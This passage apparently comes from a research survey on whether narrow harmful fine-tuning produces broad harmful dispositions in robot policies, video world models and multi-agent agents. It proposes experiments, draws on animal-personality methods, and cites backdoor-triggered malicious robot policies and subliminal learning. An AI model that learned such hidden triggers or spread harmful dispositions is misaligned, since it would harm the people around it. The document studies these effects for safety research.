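Häon and colleagues tested whether concepts from text affect a robot's movement. In simulation, they activated groups of OpenVLA neurons associated with words for "fast" or "slow". The arm moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. They then fine-tuned a version of π0 on a physical arm, using demonstrations that varied in speed or in how high the arm lifted a toy. The instructions didn't mention these differences. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. Activating the "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference.

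This result matters for the character account because a concept expressed in words selected one of several styles present in unlabeled demonstrations. In principle, a concept such as "careless" could do the same for demonstrations that vary in care. But height and speed are simple physical quantities, unlike care. Häon and colleagues warn that their groups of neurons may not distinguish "slow and careful" from "slow and stuck", and that a neuron associated with "up" may have a different effect in another task.

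Grant and colleagues found a more basic obstacle to any general disposition. They recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and inserted them into its action expert during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 trials, the robot's movements matched the first task more closely than the second, even though the camera showed a different scene. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. The inserted activations seem to have specified a path to certain coordinates rather than a goal such as picking up the toy.

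Narrow fine-tuning could therefore cause damage across many tasks through a single repeated movement. For example, a robot that learned to sweep its arm through one part of a table might knock over whatever stood there in any other task. The effect was weaker in two of the five vision-language-action models, so it may depend on how the backbone and the action expert are connected. In models where these parts are separate, Grant and colleagues found that the backbone mainly selects the goal and the expert mainly produces the movement. If so, a disposition that changes which outcomes a robot pursues is more likely to be in the backbone.

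### The search for a trait

None of the features found so far clearly resembles a trait such as recklessness or selfishness. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and identified 79 concepts, all concerning motion, objects or space.

The closest candidate for a disposition in these policies is a tendency to try again after a failure. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature has several dimensions, so that one feature can represent a position or an object's type. The researchers used a feature that tracked failure recovery to find the training data most responsible for this behavior, and they removed the behavior by hiding less than 1.4% of the training tokens. But persistence would be only one disposition, and nobody has shown that it changes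 along with others, such as force or caution.

The failure to find trait features in robot policies is weak evidence that the policies have no traits, because the searches were unlikely to detect them. Researchers looked for concepts such as "gripper near bowl", or for events visible in the arm's path. Most of the tasks involve one robot and some objects on a table, with nobody to help or obstruct. A better search would apply the method of Wang and colleagues to a policy fine-tuned on harmful actions, then use the resulting features to steer it in unrelated tasks.

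### A proposed comparison of backbones

The most informative experiment would train two policies on the same narrow action data, one with a text-trained backbone and one without, and compare only their actions. Grant and colleagues included a language-free policy, ACT, as a control. But ACT has 80 million parameters, while their other models have 450 million to 7 billion, so differences in its behavior could have many causes.

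The two policies should share one architecture. The first would start from a pretrained vision-language model, and the second from a network pretrained on images and video without captions. The second would also need a different visual encoder, because the usual encoders were trained on images paired with text. Both would then learn the same robot tasks from the same demonstrations, with an arbitrary number in place of each written instruction.

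For the narrow fine-tuning, the robot could share a simulated table with a second robot. In the harmful data, the first robot pushes the second robot's cup off the table on its way to its own target. In the control data, it makes the same movement but pushes away a piece of scrap. The tests would involve different movements and new object positions. They could check, for example, whether the first robot closes a drawer on the second robot's gripper, or takes the last part from a shared tray when it already has a spare. The simulator would record these outcomes, so no language model would have to judge them.

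Let H be the rate of harmful outcomes in the new tasks. The spillover for each type of policy is

S = H(after harmful fine-tuning) − H(after control fine-tuning),

and the contribution of text pretraining is S(text) − S(no text). Suppose the rates are 30% and 12% for the text-trained policy, and 17% and 12% for the other (the numbers are invented). Spillover would be 18 points with text and 5 without, so text pretraining would account for 13 points. This comparison is fair only if both policies were equally skilled beforehand and learned the harmful push equally well. The policy without text will probably need more demonstrations to reach that level.

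If both policies showed similar spillover, text would not be necessary for it, and the explanation would have to be shared computation or the demonstrators' habits. If only the text-trained policy showed spillover, that would support the character account, but not conclusively, because captions may just give a network better features for recognizing other agents and their belongings. Researchers could then repeat the fine-tuning while deleting directions associated with words such as "reckless" and "hostile", as Nadaf did in a language model. If the robot still learned to push the cup but no longer caused harm elsewhere, the original fine-tuning probably caused that harm through those concepts.

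If neither policy showed spillover, researchers should first check whether the text-trained policy still represented harm after robot training. A probe could test this before the narrow fine-tuning begins. If the probe could not detect the concept at that point, the experiment would provide little evidence about how a policy with a better-preserved backbone would behave.

A cheaper pilot study could reuse policies from security research. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) cites an attack in which a hidden trigger makes a robot policy act maliciously. Such a policy has already learned a narrow harmful behavior, so researchers could test it on unrelated tasks, with and without the trigger. They could then compare it with a policy whose trigger causes a harmless movement.

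## Video world models that generate people and other agents

A robot policy outputs the movements of one machine, whereas a video world model can generate scenes in which people help, shove or cheat one another. Researchers could therefore measure many kinds of conduct in its output, but it is less clear whose dispositions that conduct would reveal. As of December 2026, no published study appears to fine-tune an image or video generator on one narrow kind of bad conduct and then score unrelated conduct in its output.

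### How the models predict frames

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, describe each step of an interactive model as

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ),

where oₜ₊₁ is the next frame, Hₜ is the history of frames and actions, aₜ is the current action (such as a key press) and cₜ is any extra input, such as text. An ordinary video generator receives one prompt and produces all its frames together. An interactive model has to go forward in time, because the user hasn't chosen the later actions yet.

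Most of these models use diffusion. In one common version, developers mix a real clip x with random noise ε,

x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε,

and train a network to predict ε − x from the mixture. To generate a clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

Predicting people well may require a model to represent what they want, even though this training objective doesn't explicitly include people or their motives. Suppose a woman comes in from the heat and opens a refrigerator. A model that infers she is thirsty will give more probability to frames in which she takes out a drink. This is the same inference as in the mixture formula for imitating agents, with frames in place of actions. Once her hand is on the bottle, however, the model can predict the next second from her motion alone. Inferring motives therefore improves predictions mainly when a clip includes the moment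 when someone chooses what to do.

In *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a physical world model from a mental one, which represents an agent's intentions and preferences. They suggest that mental world models may emerge inside advanced physical ones. The evidence for this forecast is mixed so far.

### Three possible carriers of a disposition

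Generated characters are the people and animals whose behavior the model has to predict by itself. If fine-tuning the model on videos of one kind of cruelty made these characters crueler in other scenes, that would be the closest parallel to emergent misalignment.

The user-controlled agent is different because its choices come from outside the model. Fine-tuning could still change how the model depicts the results of those choices, for example by turning a light push into a violent one, but this would be a change in the simulated world rather than in any agent's disposition.

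A policy trained on experience that a world model simulates could also acquire a disposition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how developers can train such a policy. If fine-tuning stopped generated people from reacting to being shoved, the policy could learn that shoving has no consequences. It would then be rough because the simulation was faulty, even if the generated people were as kind as before. Some newer systems predict frames and actions together, and in these, fine-tuning on video could change the actions more directly through shared features.

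### MindWorldBench

A video model that can't make a character act on a stated belief or desire is unlikely to simulate stable temperaments. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 image-to-video models, which generate video from a starting image, could do this. Their 744 prompts describe what a person in the image perceives, believes or wants, without naming an action. For example, a prompt might state that a man believes an object is in a certain box, although the image shows that the box is empty. The correct video shows him opening that box.

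Each of the 372 images has two prompts that differ in one mental state. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judged whether the person did what the mental state implied and whether the rest of the scene stayed consistent. On a sample of 100 videos, it agreed with the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time about the action and 89% of the time about the scene. These are the results for five of the models:

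| Model | Visual quality (1–5) | Action fits mental state | Scene stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 47.2% | 66.3% |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 23.0% | 68.3% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 11.9% | 58.7% |

Video quality was evidently not a good guide to whether the behavior shown was sensible. If the two prompts for an image call for different actions, a model that always generated the same action would be right half the time, and only Veo 3.1 had a higher action score than that. The models with very low scores probably often showed neither action.

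In one common failure, which Li and colleagues call omniscient bias, characters acted on the true state of the scene instead of on what they believed. In the example, the man would go to where the object really was.

Success on both prompts for an image is better evidence that a model uses the mental state. Veo 3.1 succeeded on both in 54.2% of pairs, Wan 2.6 in 51.1% and LTX 2.3 in 8.3%. But these figures can't cover the same videos as the table, because Wan 2.6 couldn't be right on both prompts in 51.1% of pairs and score only 39.0% overall. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, though the ranking of the best and worst models is probably right.

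A disposition is more like a desire than a belief, and Veo 3.1 did about equally well on both (61.6% and 58.3%). However, the benchmark states the desire in words and tests a single action, so it doesn't test whether a character keeps a tendency that no prompt mentions.

A model might also represent a person's mental state without showing it in the video it generates. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for physical laws, which video generators often violate in their output. They ran the generation process backward from real clips to noise, recorded the activations, and trained probes on them to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. The probes averaged about 81% accuracy in the best of three models, but only 50%, which is chance, on the compressed video that the network receives as input, so the network had computed the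 information itself. Researchers could use the same method on clips of people to test whether a model distinguishes a man who believes an empty box is full from one who knows it is empty.

### Games in which every player has a controller

Multiplayer world models generate several players who share a world, but the two best examples leave little room for simulated dispositions because they receive the players' actions as input.

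*Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates the views of two Minecraft players at once. Its training data contain 12.64 million frames from 9,240 episodes, most of them 6 to 26 seconds long. Preprogrammed bots play every episode, in which they build, mine, chase each other or fight. Each episode runs a script from a shared library, so a bot that attacks in one episode need not be more aggressive in the next, and the data contain no temperaments for a model to learn.

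Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiWorld*, recorded 500 hours of real people playing *It Takes Two*, a cooperative game for two, and kept the 100 hours with clear actions and a stable camera. They also generated several thousand episodes of two to four simulated robots working together. The human players may well have had individual styles, but the model has little reason to represent them. If d is a player's temperament, then

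p(next frames | history, actions, d) ≈ p(next frames | history, actions).

A player's temperament helps to predict what the player will do next, but in these models the input already contains the player's next action. The person pressing the keys therefore determines how kindly or cruelly the player behaves.

The exceptions are characters that no player controls. Minecraft has animals and monsters, and Solaris has to predict their behavior from earlier frames. These creatures follow fixed rules for each species, so they aren't a promising substitute for people. It would be better to retrain a model like MultiWorld with one player's actions hidden. The model would then have to predict how a human partner responds, and inferring that partner's style would improve its predictions. A competitive game would suit this experiment better than *It Takes Two*, which gives players few reasons to be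 selfish.

### Could further training select a kind of character?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues has a counterpart for video. Pretraining on clips of many people would leave a model able to generate a large cast, and further training would change which kinds of people appear. However, a language model's later training mostly concerns one role, the Assistant, while a video model has no such role and each clip has a new cast. Fine-tuning on clips of callous behavior could make callous people more common in every scene, or it could attach callousness to the faces, clothes or places in those clips, which would be a much narrower change.

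As with imitating agents, the broader outcome is plausible only if the pretraining data linked different kinds of bad conduct. The most direct link would be footage of the same people in several situations, which clips of a few seconds rarely show. Films provide an indirect link through appearance, because directors often give villains the same scowls, dark clothes and dim lighting. A model could learn from these conventions that a certain look goes with many kinds of cruelty, without following any individual across scenes.

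To learn the direct link, that a man who was rude in one room is likely to be rude in the next, a model has to retain information about him between the two. According to Liu and colleagues, many interactive models update only what is in view, so a place may be inconsistent when the camera returns to it. A person who leaves the frame and comes back may be inconsistent in the same way.

Characters also have to remain the same people throughout a clip. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 works on world models in *From Generation to Simulation*. The problems they list include objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift over long clips, and identical actions that have different results at different times. If a character's face and clothes drift, it is hard to attribute consistent conduct to that character.

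These limits make it less likely that current models formed the necessary links during pretraining. They matter less for whether a model can show a change after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning alters the weights. Callous people could become more common from the first second of every new clip, which a test could detect using short clips. A negative result would apply mainly to today's models and would not rule out the effect in models with longer memories.

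Video models already have directions in their activations that affect whether their clips are safe, and narrow fine-tuning could strengthen these. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, had nine models generate clips from risky prompts and used an automatic classifier to label each clip safe or unsafe. For each model, they found the single direction in its activations that best separated the two groups. Adding this direction early in generation raised the average share of safe clips from 51% to 74% on one benchmark and from 25% to 46% on another. The improvement remained when they scored the clips with a second classifier that was not used to find the direction.

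The prompts covered many kinds of harm, so the models apparently represent these partly in common, as we would expect from the shared-computation account. But the labels describe the content of a clip, not the character of anyone in it. The direction may represent blood and nudity more than cruelty, and it might not activate at all for a clip of a man who quietly ignores someone in need.

### The nearest fine-tuning experiments

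Further training of image and video generators has side effects. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to maximize a reward inserted unrequested people and drifted toward an animated style late in training. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) found shifts in style and visual distortions in video models trained on learned rewards. These spillover effects involve content and appearance rather than conduct.

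Other studies examine models from which developers have tried to remove certain content. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers erased the concept of a car from an image generator and then fine-tuned it. Cars returned even when the prompt was "a photo of an airplane". In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), human raters assessed a model edited to avoid unsafe images. Of 43 images they had rated safe, 12 changed category after fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) and *SPQR* (2025) study the same problem with harmless fine-tuning data.

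The model could already generate the returning content before an edit suppressed it, much as the symbol network's second round of training suppressed variant 2. So these studies don't show that learning one harmful behavior produces others. A test for spillover needs a control model fine-tuned on harmless data, because any further training might weaken an earlier safety edit.

In the closest study, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love cats and had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these numbers alone. They then used this copy as the text encoder, the part that reads the prompt, in the image generator Qwen-Image, and left the rest of the generator unchanged. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points.

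Narrow training on text can therefore change pictures unrelated to the training data, but only the topic carried over reliably. When the first model was instructed to hate cats, the generator drew more cats for prompts about both a loved animal (up 7.8 points) and a hated one (up 15.1 points). Colors and art styles hardly changed. Fine-tuning on callousness might similarly make callousness a more frequent subject without making generated people more inclined to it.

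### A proposed video test

The test proposed here would fine-tune an image-to-video model on short clips of actors at a railway station. In the callous clips, people in green jackets walk past a traveler who has fallen and is reaching out for help. There would be three control models:

| Control clips | What they would rule out |
|---|---|
| The same actors stop and help | Effects of the actors, the jackets and the station |
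| The actors walk past a mechanic working on the floor | Effects of the movement itself |
| The actors walk backward through the station | Effects of learning any unusual behavior |

The mechanic plays the same role as the computer security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, but without words. The backward walkers are needed because odd but harmless data can also produce bad scores. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers counted as misaligned, a rate similar to some reported for malicious data.

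Each model would then generate video from starting images of kitchens, offices and playgrounds. Some images would present a chance to help, such as a child who has dropped a box of crayons. Others would present a chance for aggression, such as two people reaching for one chair. Others would present a chance to break a rule, such as an open gate with a no-entry sign. Researchers should score helping, aggression and rule-breaking separately, as Domingues and colleagues did with misbehavior in language models.

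Green jackets should appear in half of the test images. If only people in green jackets became callous, the model would have learned a stereotype about one kind of person. If everyone became callous but only at stations, it would have learned to associate callousness with that setting. A broad change would affect people without green jackets in new settings, on more than one of the three measures.

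Since a topic can spread without any change in attitude, the scores should also allow for how often an occasion for harm arises:

P(harm) = P(occasion) × P(harm | occasion).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model generates a quarrel in 20% of clips and the fine-tuned model does so in 40%, and that half of the quarrels turn violent in both cases. Violence has doubled, from 10% to 20% of clips, but the characters are no more violent once they quarrel. Only a change in the share of quarrels that turn violent would suggest a change of disposition. Starting a clip from a given image fixes much of the situation, though the model can still add people or events.

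Before fine-tuning, researchers should check that the original model's characters sometimes help and sometimes don't, and that a prompt describing a person as callous makes that person help less. MindWorldBench results suggest that many models would fail this check. If a model fails, finding no spillover after fine-tuning would be uninformative.

Callous and kind clips can differ in ways unrelated to morality. For instance, helping a traveler takes longer than walking past. All the clips should therefore have the same length, lighting and camera positions, and similar amounts of motion.

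**Captions and text encoders.** Researchers should freeze the text encoder and leave the prompt blank during both fine-tuning and the main test, so that any change must come from the video network. But that network probably learned from captioned clips, so it may still group people whom captions describe with the same word, such as "cruel". Repeating the test with a model pretrained without captions or a text-trained image encoder would remove this influence. In a separate experiment, researchers could fine-tune only the text encoder on written stories about callous travelers. If generated people then behaved worse in other situations, it would show that training on language alone is enough to produce the effect.

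A robot simulator can record harmful outcomes directly, but most video models can't. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user query the state of objects or the physical settings, so researchers have to judge the images. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a safety test for video generators, automates this by sending several frames of each clip to GPT-4, but a few frames can miss a shove or make a rescue look like a robbery.

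A judge's errors distort comparisons most when they differ between models. If fine-tuning made the video darker, a judge might mislabel 8% of peaceful clips from the callous model as aggressive but only 3% of those from a control, which would create a false effect of about five percentage points. To measure this bias, researchers could darken the control clips in the same way and have the judge score them again. They should also ask the judge about events, such as whether anyone picked up the crayons, rather than whether a person seems callous. Human raters who don't know which model made each clip should check a sample from every model.

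## How animal researchers find personality without asking

Animals can't describe their own dispositions, so biologists infer them from behavior. They test the same animals repeatedly in several kinds of situations and look for differences between individuals that persist. In *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* (2007), Réale, Reader and colleagues define personality as differences in behavior that are consistent over time or across situations, deliberately leaving out any claim about emotions or motives. By this definition, an animal that grows calmer with age can still have a nervous personality if it remains more nervous than others of its kind.

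### Repeatability

Suppose that researchers record how long each of many fish stays out of its shelter, on several different days. The times vary partly because the fish differ from one another and partly because each fish varies from day to day. Repeatability is the share of the variation that lies between individuals:

R = V_B / (V_B + V_W),

where V_B is the variance of the individuals' long-run averages and V_W is the variance of one individual's measurements around its own average. If V_B is 0.6 and V_W is 1.0, then R = 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. This is also the correlation to expect between two measurements of the same individual.

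Repeatability, the share of variance in a behaviour that lies between individuals, averages 0.37 across 759 published estimates from 98 species. In *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, a study of wild crickets, shyness had a variance of 0.30 between individuals and 0.90 within them, so its repeatability was 0.25. *Active crocodiles are less sociable* followed 118 crocodiles for ten years and found repeatabilities from 0.13 for sociability to 0.37 for daily activity.

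An animal's behavior often depends more on its circumstances than on which individual it is. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, the repeatability of aggression was 0.14 for individuals and 0.27 for social events, so the social event explained about twice as much of the variation as the individual elephant did. A single aggressive act is therefore weak evidence of an aggressive disposition.

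### Behavioral syndromes

Repeatability describes one behavior at a time. In *Behavioral syndromes*, Sih, Bell and Johnson (2004) define a behavioral syndrome as a set of behaviors that correlate between individuals across two or more situations. They define a situation as a set of conditions at one time, such as the presence of a predator, and a context as a function of behavior, such as feeding, mating or fighting. For example, all the animals may become less aggressive when a predator appears, but if there is a syndrome, the most aggressive ones will tend to remain more aggressive than the others.

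In a behavioral syndrome, a tendency that helps an animal in one context can harm it in another. Sih and colleagues describe a species of fishing spider in which some females attack every male that approaches, and so never mate. The researchers who studied it suggested that natural selection favored voracious feeding in young females, and that this tendency later carried over into courtship. If they are right, strong selection on one behavior also changed a behavior it did not target, much as narrow fine-tuning might.

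A behavioral syndrome is the closest biological counterpart of a disposition cluster, but *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* points out that only a group of individuals can have one. A single fish that is bold and aggressive may just have two unrelated habits, and so may a single fine-tuned agent that blocks its partner and hoards food.

The three-spined stickleback, a small fish, is one of the best-studied examples. In 1976, Huntingford reported that sticklebacks more aggressive toward other fish were also bolder. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Behavioral Syndromes*, Bell shows that this link depends on where the fish live and what has happened to them. She measured boldness by how long a fish kept eating under the threat of a predator, and aggressiveness by how much it turned toward and attacked another stickleback.

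| Sticklebacks | Number of fish | Correlation of boldness and aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Navarro population | 29 | 0.52 |
| Putah population | 42 | 0.13 |
| Experimental group before predation | 136 | 0.13 |
| Survivors after predation | 60 | 0.46 |

The two populations face different levels of predation. In the experiment, exposure to real predators produced a new syndrome, while a control group showed none before or after. Bell attributes the syndrome partly to selective survival and partly to changes in the survivors' behavior.

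Consistent differences in single behaviors don't guarantee a syndrome. Bell and Peeke (2012) recorded how sticklebacks responded to food, a male intruder and a female carrying eggs. Individual fish differed substantially in their responses to all three, but these responses did not correlate with one another. As its title indicates, *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* found that traits were repeatable over the long term but syndromes were unstable. Agents trained in one environment might likewise show a cluster of harmful behaviors that agents of the same design trained elsewhere would lack.

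### Why correlation over time is not enough

Suppose hunger makes a fish leave its shelter sooner and attack more. Over a month, one fish's boldness and aggressiveness would rise and fall together. But if every fish responded to hunger the same way and had the same long-run averages, there would be no syndrome. *No personality without experience?*, a study of tadpoles, therefore warns that a raw correlation between behaviors doesn't prove that a syndrome exists.

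If two behaviors have repeatabilities R₁ and R₂, the raw correlation is

r = r_B √(R₁R₂) + r_W √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)),

where r_B is the correlation between individuals' long-run averages and r_W is the correlation between day-to-day departures from those averages. Let both repeatabilities be 0.375. If r_B is 0 and r_W is 0.6, the raw correlation is 0.375, although there is no syndrome at all. If r_B is 0.8 and r_W is −0.4, it is only 0.05, which hides a strong one. Separating the two requires several measurements of each behavior in each individual. For the Navarro and Putah sticklebacks, Bell also cites a breeding study that found the same difference in genetic correlations, which daily changes in hunger could not produce.

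The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. Over 1,000 episodes, a single agent might block its partner and hoard food in the same episodes only because food was scarce in those episodes.

### Known errors in personality tests

A test may not measure the trait it is named after. In *Animal personality*, Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2013) ask what behavioural ecologists are measuring. In the open-field test, for example, researchers place an animal in an unfamiliar arena and record how far it moves. Réale and colleagues note that the distance may reflect exploration, fear or how active the animal is. Similarly, an agent that takes most of the food in a "selfishness test" may only be faster than its partner.

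They recommend measuring each trait with at least two tests and checking that the results agree. They also recommend measuring activity separately in a safe, familiar place. For an agent, the equivalent would be recording its speed when it is alone and has no one to deprive.

Two names can also refer to one trait. In great tits, early exploration and later risk-taking had a genetic correlation of 0.85. Réale and colleagues suggest that both tests may have measured the same trait, though the original researchers interpreted the correlation as a link between two. Other tests can't distinguish individuals because all the animals react alike. When Réale put a small ball near foraging chipmunks, they ignored it or pushed it aside to reach the seeds underneath. A pair of wool socks made them hesitate, some for much longer than others.

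Another error is to mistake a temporary state for a trait. Hunger can make a normally cautious animal take risks, and *Recent social conditions affect boldness repeatability in individual sticklebacks* found that recent housing conditions can change how consistent a fish appears. Trained agents have states too, such as a simulated energy level or the contents of their memory. If a policy infers whom it is imitating from its own early moves, it may behave aggressively for one whole episode and calmly in the next. Experimenters should therefore clear the agent's memory between measurements and vary its starting conditions.

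Giving the same test twice causes different problems in animals and in models. Great tits explored a new room faster on their second visit, especially if it came soon after the first, so the second test no longer measured a response to novelty. A network with frozen weights doesn't learn between tests, but if it always chooses its most probable action and the environment has no randomness, it will repeat the first episode exactly. Repeatability would then be 1 in any test where agents differed at all, but this wouldn't show how an agent would act from a slightly different start.

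Two tests that measure the same thing also can't reveal a syndrome, even if they have different names. Réale and colleagues raise the possibility that Huntingford's tests of aggression, exploration and response to predators in sticklebacks all measured fear of an unfamiliar aquarium. Similarly, an agent that moves erratically whenever the walls have a new color could appear reckless in several games meant to test different behaviors.

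### What counts as an individual

The following definitions would carry these methods over to trained models:

| Term | In animals | In trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One animal | One independent training run |
| Repeated measurement | The same test on another day | A new episode with a different start |
| Context | Feeding, mating or fighting | A kind of task, such as foraging or sharing a corridor |
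| Situation | Predator present or absent | Partner present or absent, food scarce or plentiful |
| State | Hunger | Energy level, memory or earlier events in the episode |

An independent run starts from its own random weights and gathers its own experience, while an episode is only one measurement of one agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the random weights to nature and the experience to nurture, and shows the learning of 30 maze agents next to that of 10 rats.

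Copies of a network can't replace separate runs. If 100 copies each play 100 episodes, all of them have the same long-run average, so V_B is zero and any differences between them are due to chance. The 10,000 episodes describe a single individual very precisely, but they contain no information about whether another run would behave the same way.

Copies that receive separate fine-tuning are an intermediate case, rather like identical twins raised apart. Their total variance has three parts:

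V = V_base + V_tune + V_episode.

Suppose these are 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0. Runs that differ in both their original training and their fine-tuning have a repeatability of (0.4 + 0.2) / 1.6 = 0.375. Among copies of one original network, V_base is zero, so repeatability falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. Such copies can show how different fine-tuning affects that network, but they share its quirks, as with Brown and Young's maze agents. The ten repetitions of the insecure-code experiment have the same limitation because they all started from the same GPT-4o.

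Models have one large advantage over animals, which is that they can take a test thousands of times without tiring. The average of k measurements has a repeatability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

If R is 0.375 for a single episode, averaging over 20 episodes raises it to 0.92. After that, the main limit is the number of runs. With eight runs, a correlation between two behaviors would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however many episodes each agent played.

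Researchers should also avoid pooling agents that received harmful fine-tuning with those that received control fine-tuning. If the harmful training raised both blocking and hoarding, the pooled agents would show a correlation even if the two behaviors were unrelated within each group. That correlation would reflect the effect of the training, which comparing group averages measures more directly. To count as a syndrome, the correlation has to appear among agents with the same training. If a syndrome exists before fine-tuning, researchers can test whether training on one of its behaviors also shifts the others.

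### Artificial agents studied as individuals

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report both repeatability and correlations between different behaviors across independently trained agents. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) explain that this is partly because reinforcement learning studies usually report the best or average run and treat differences between runs as noise. When several agents learn together, developers often have them share one set of parameters, which limits their individuality from the start.

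Govoni and colleagues doubt that random seeds alone will reliably produce agents that differ from one another as much as animals do. But early experience can magnify small differences. An agent that gets one bad outcome from an option may avoid it and never learn that it is usually good. Govoni and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after a person who touches one hot stove and then stays away from all stoves.

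*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) provides the best numerical example. The researchers trained eight artificial fish, four orange and four blue, each in a virtual tank with others of its own color. The fish had the same network design but different starting weights and experiences, and they learned only from a reward for encountering things they could not predict. The researchers then froze the networks and gave each fish 1,000 trials in which it could swim toward a group of either color.

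All eight fish preferred their own color, but five spent more than 90% of their time near it and the other three only 55% to 63%. Similar training produced clearly different individuals. In a second experiment, all eight shared a tank, and a fish's identity again strongly predicted how closely it kept to its own color.

McGraw and colleagues report F statistics, which compare the variation between fish with the variation within them. With n trials per fish, these convert to repeatability by

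R = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n).

For 1,000 trials, the first experiment's F of 8.923 gives a repeatability of 0.008, and the second's F of 720.5 gives 0.42. The first figure can't be right, because the differences between the fish imply a repeatability above 0.1 even if each fish was as erratic as possible. The results therefore show that the fish differed, but don't reliably show how much of the variation those differences explain. Both experiments also measured attraction to a familiar color, so even a perfect correlation between them would be evidence of one trait, not a syndrome.

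*PEPA* (2026) gave an agent personalities written in ordinary language. The researchers presented the same three situations to each personality ten times, and the "lazy" one consistently favored resting and saving energy. The repeated trials show that the descriptions had distinguishable effects, but because those effects came from text, they can't show whether training without language produces stable dispositions.

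Researchers can also miss individual differences when they choose which agents to analyze. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) describes 20 training runs of simulated fish that ended with similar total rewards. The researchers ranked the runs by how much food the fish ate and how strongly larger fish dominated smaller ones. They preferred runs that scored high on both and chose one as the standard example.

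This is reasonable for studying how dominance works, but a study of personality would need all 20 runs. As with the sticklebacks that survived predation, selecting individuals by two traits can change the correlation between them. If researchers kept every run that was high in either skill or aggression, those runs would tend to show a negative correlation between the two, even if the full set had none.

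## Using multi-agent games to detect selfish or aggressive spillover

Researchers can use multi-agent games to test whether several harmful dispositions change together, because agents in these games can affect each other in different ways. The games don't require language, since an agent's moves show what it takes, whom it blocks and whether it helps. Many suitable games already exist, but as of December 2026, no published study appears to have made a non-linguistic agent selfish or aggressive in one game and then measured its behavior in others.

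### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, individuals can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. In the game Clean Up, for example, players earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and players have to leave the orchard to clean it. Each player would therefore prefer to eat while the others clean.

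*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games, uses a formal definition of a social dilemma. Players must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, and more than someone who cooperates while the others defect. A player must also earn more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or both. The researchers tested the games against this definition by mixing agents trained on the group's reward with agents trained on their own. They found greed in Clean Up, because a player can live off the others once enough of them are cleaning. They found fear in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if players leave some uneaten. A single selfish player can strip a patch permanently, so the others lose by holding back.

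An agent that overharvests among greedy partners may therefore only be protecting itself. The same problem arises in Stag Hunts, which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and gathering food alone. Suppose a joint hunt pays each player 2, gathering pays 1 and hunting alone pays −2. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is better for a selfish player when

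2p − 2(1 − p) > 1,

which requires p to be above 0.75. For a player who values the partner's reward as much as its own, the threshold is only 0.375. An agent that refuses to hunt could be selfish, or it could simply expect its partner to stay away.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also found that giving just one of the two agents a concern for its partner was almost as effective as giving it to both. When partners learn, a change in one agent changes the other's behavior, so a test for spillover should use partners with fixed behavior.

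### Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest collection of such games, with more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Each scenario places the agents under test with a background population, a set of partners they did not meet in training. Some partners follow a script. For example, one cleans the river only while at least two others are cleaning, and another takes revenge when a player collects its coins. Researchers could test an agent with the same partners before and after fine-tuning.

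The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents under test, which is a poor measure of how they treat others. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the background population's reward as a secondary measure of side effects, which would be more useful for detecting spillover. It still can't distinguish malice from clumsiness. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random scored higher than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of its skilled partners, while the trained agents interfered with them.

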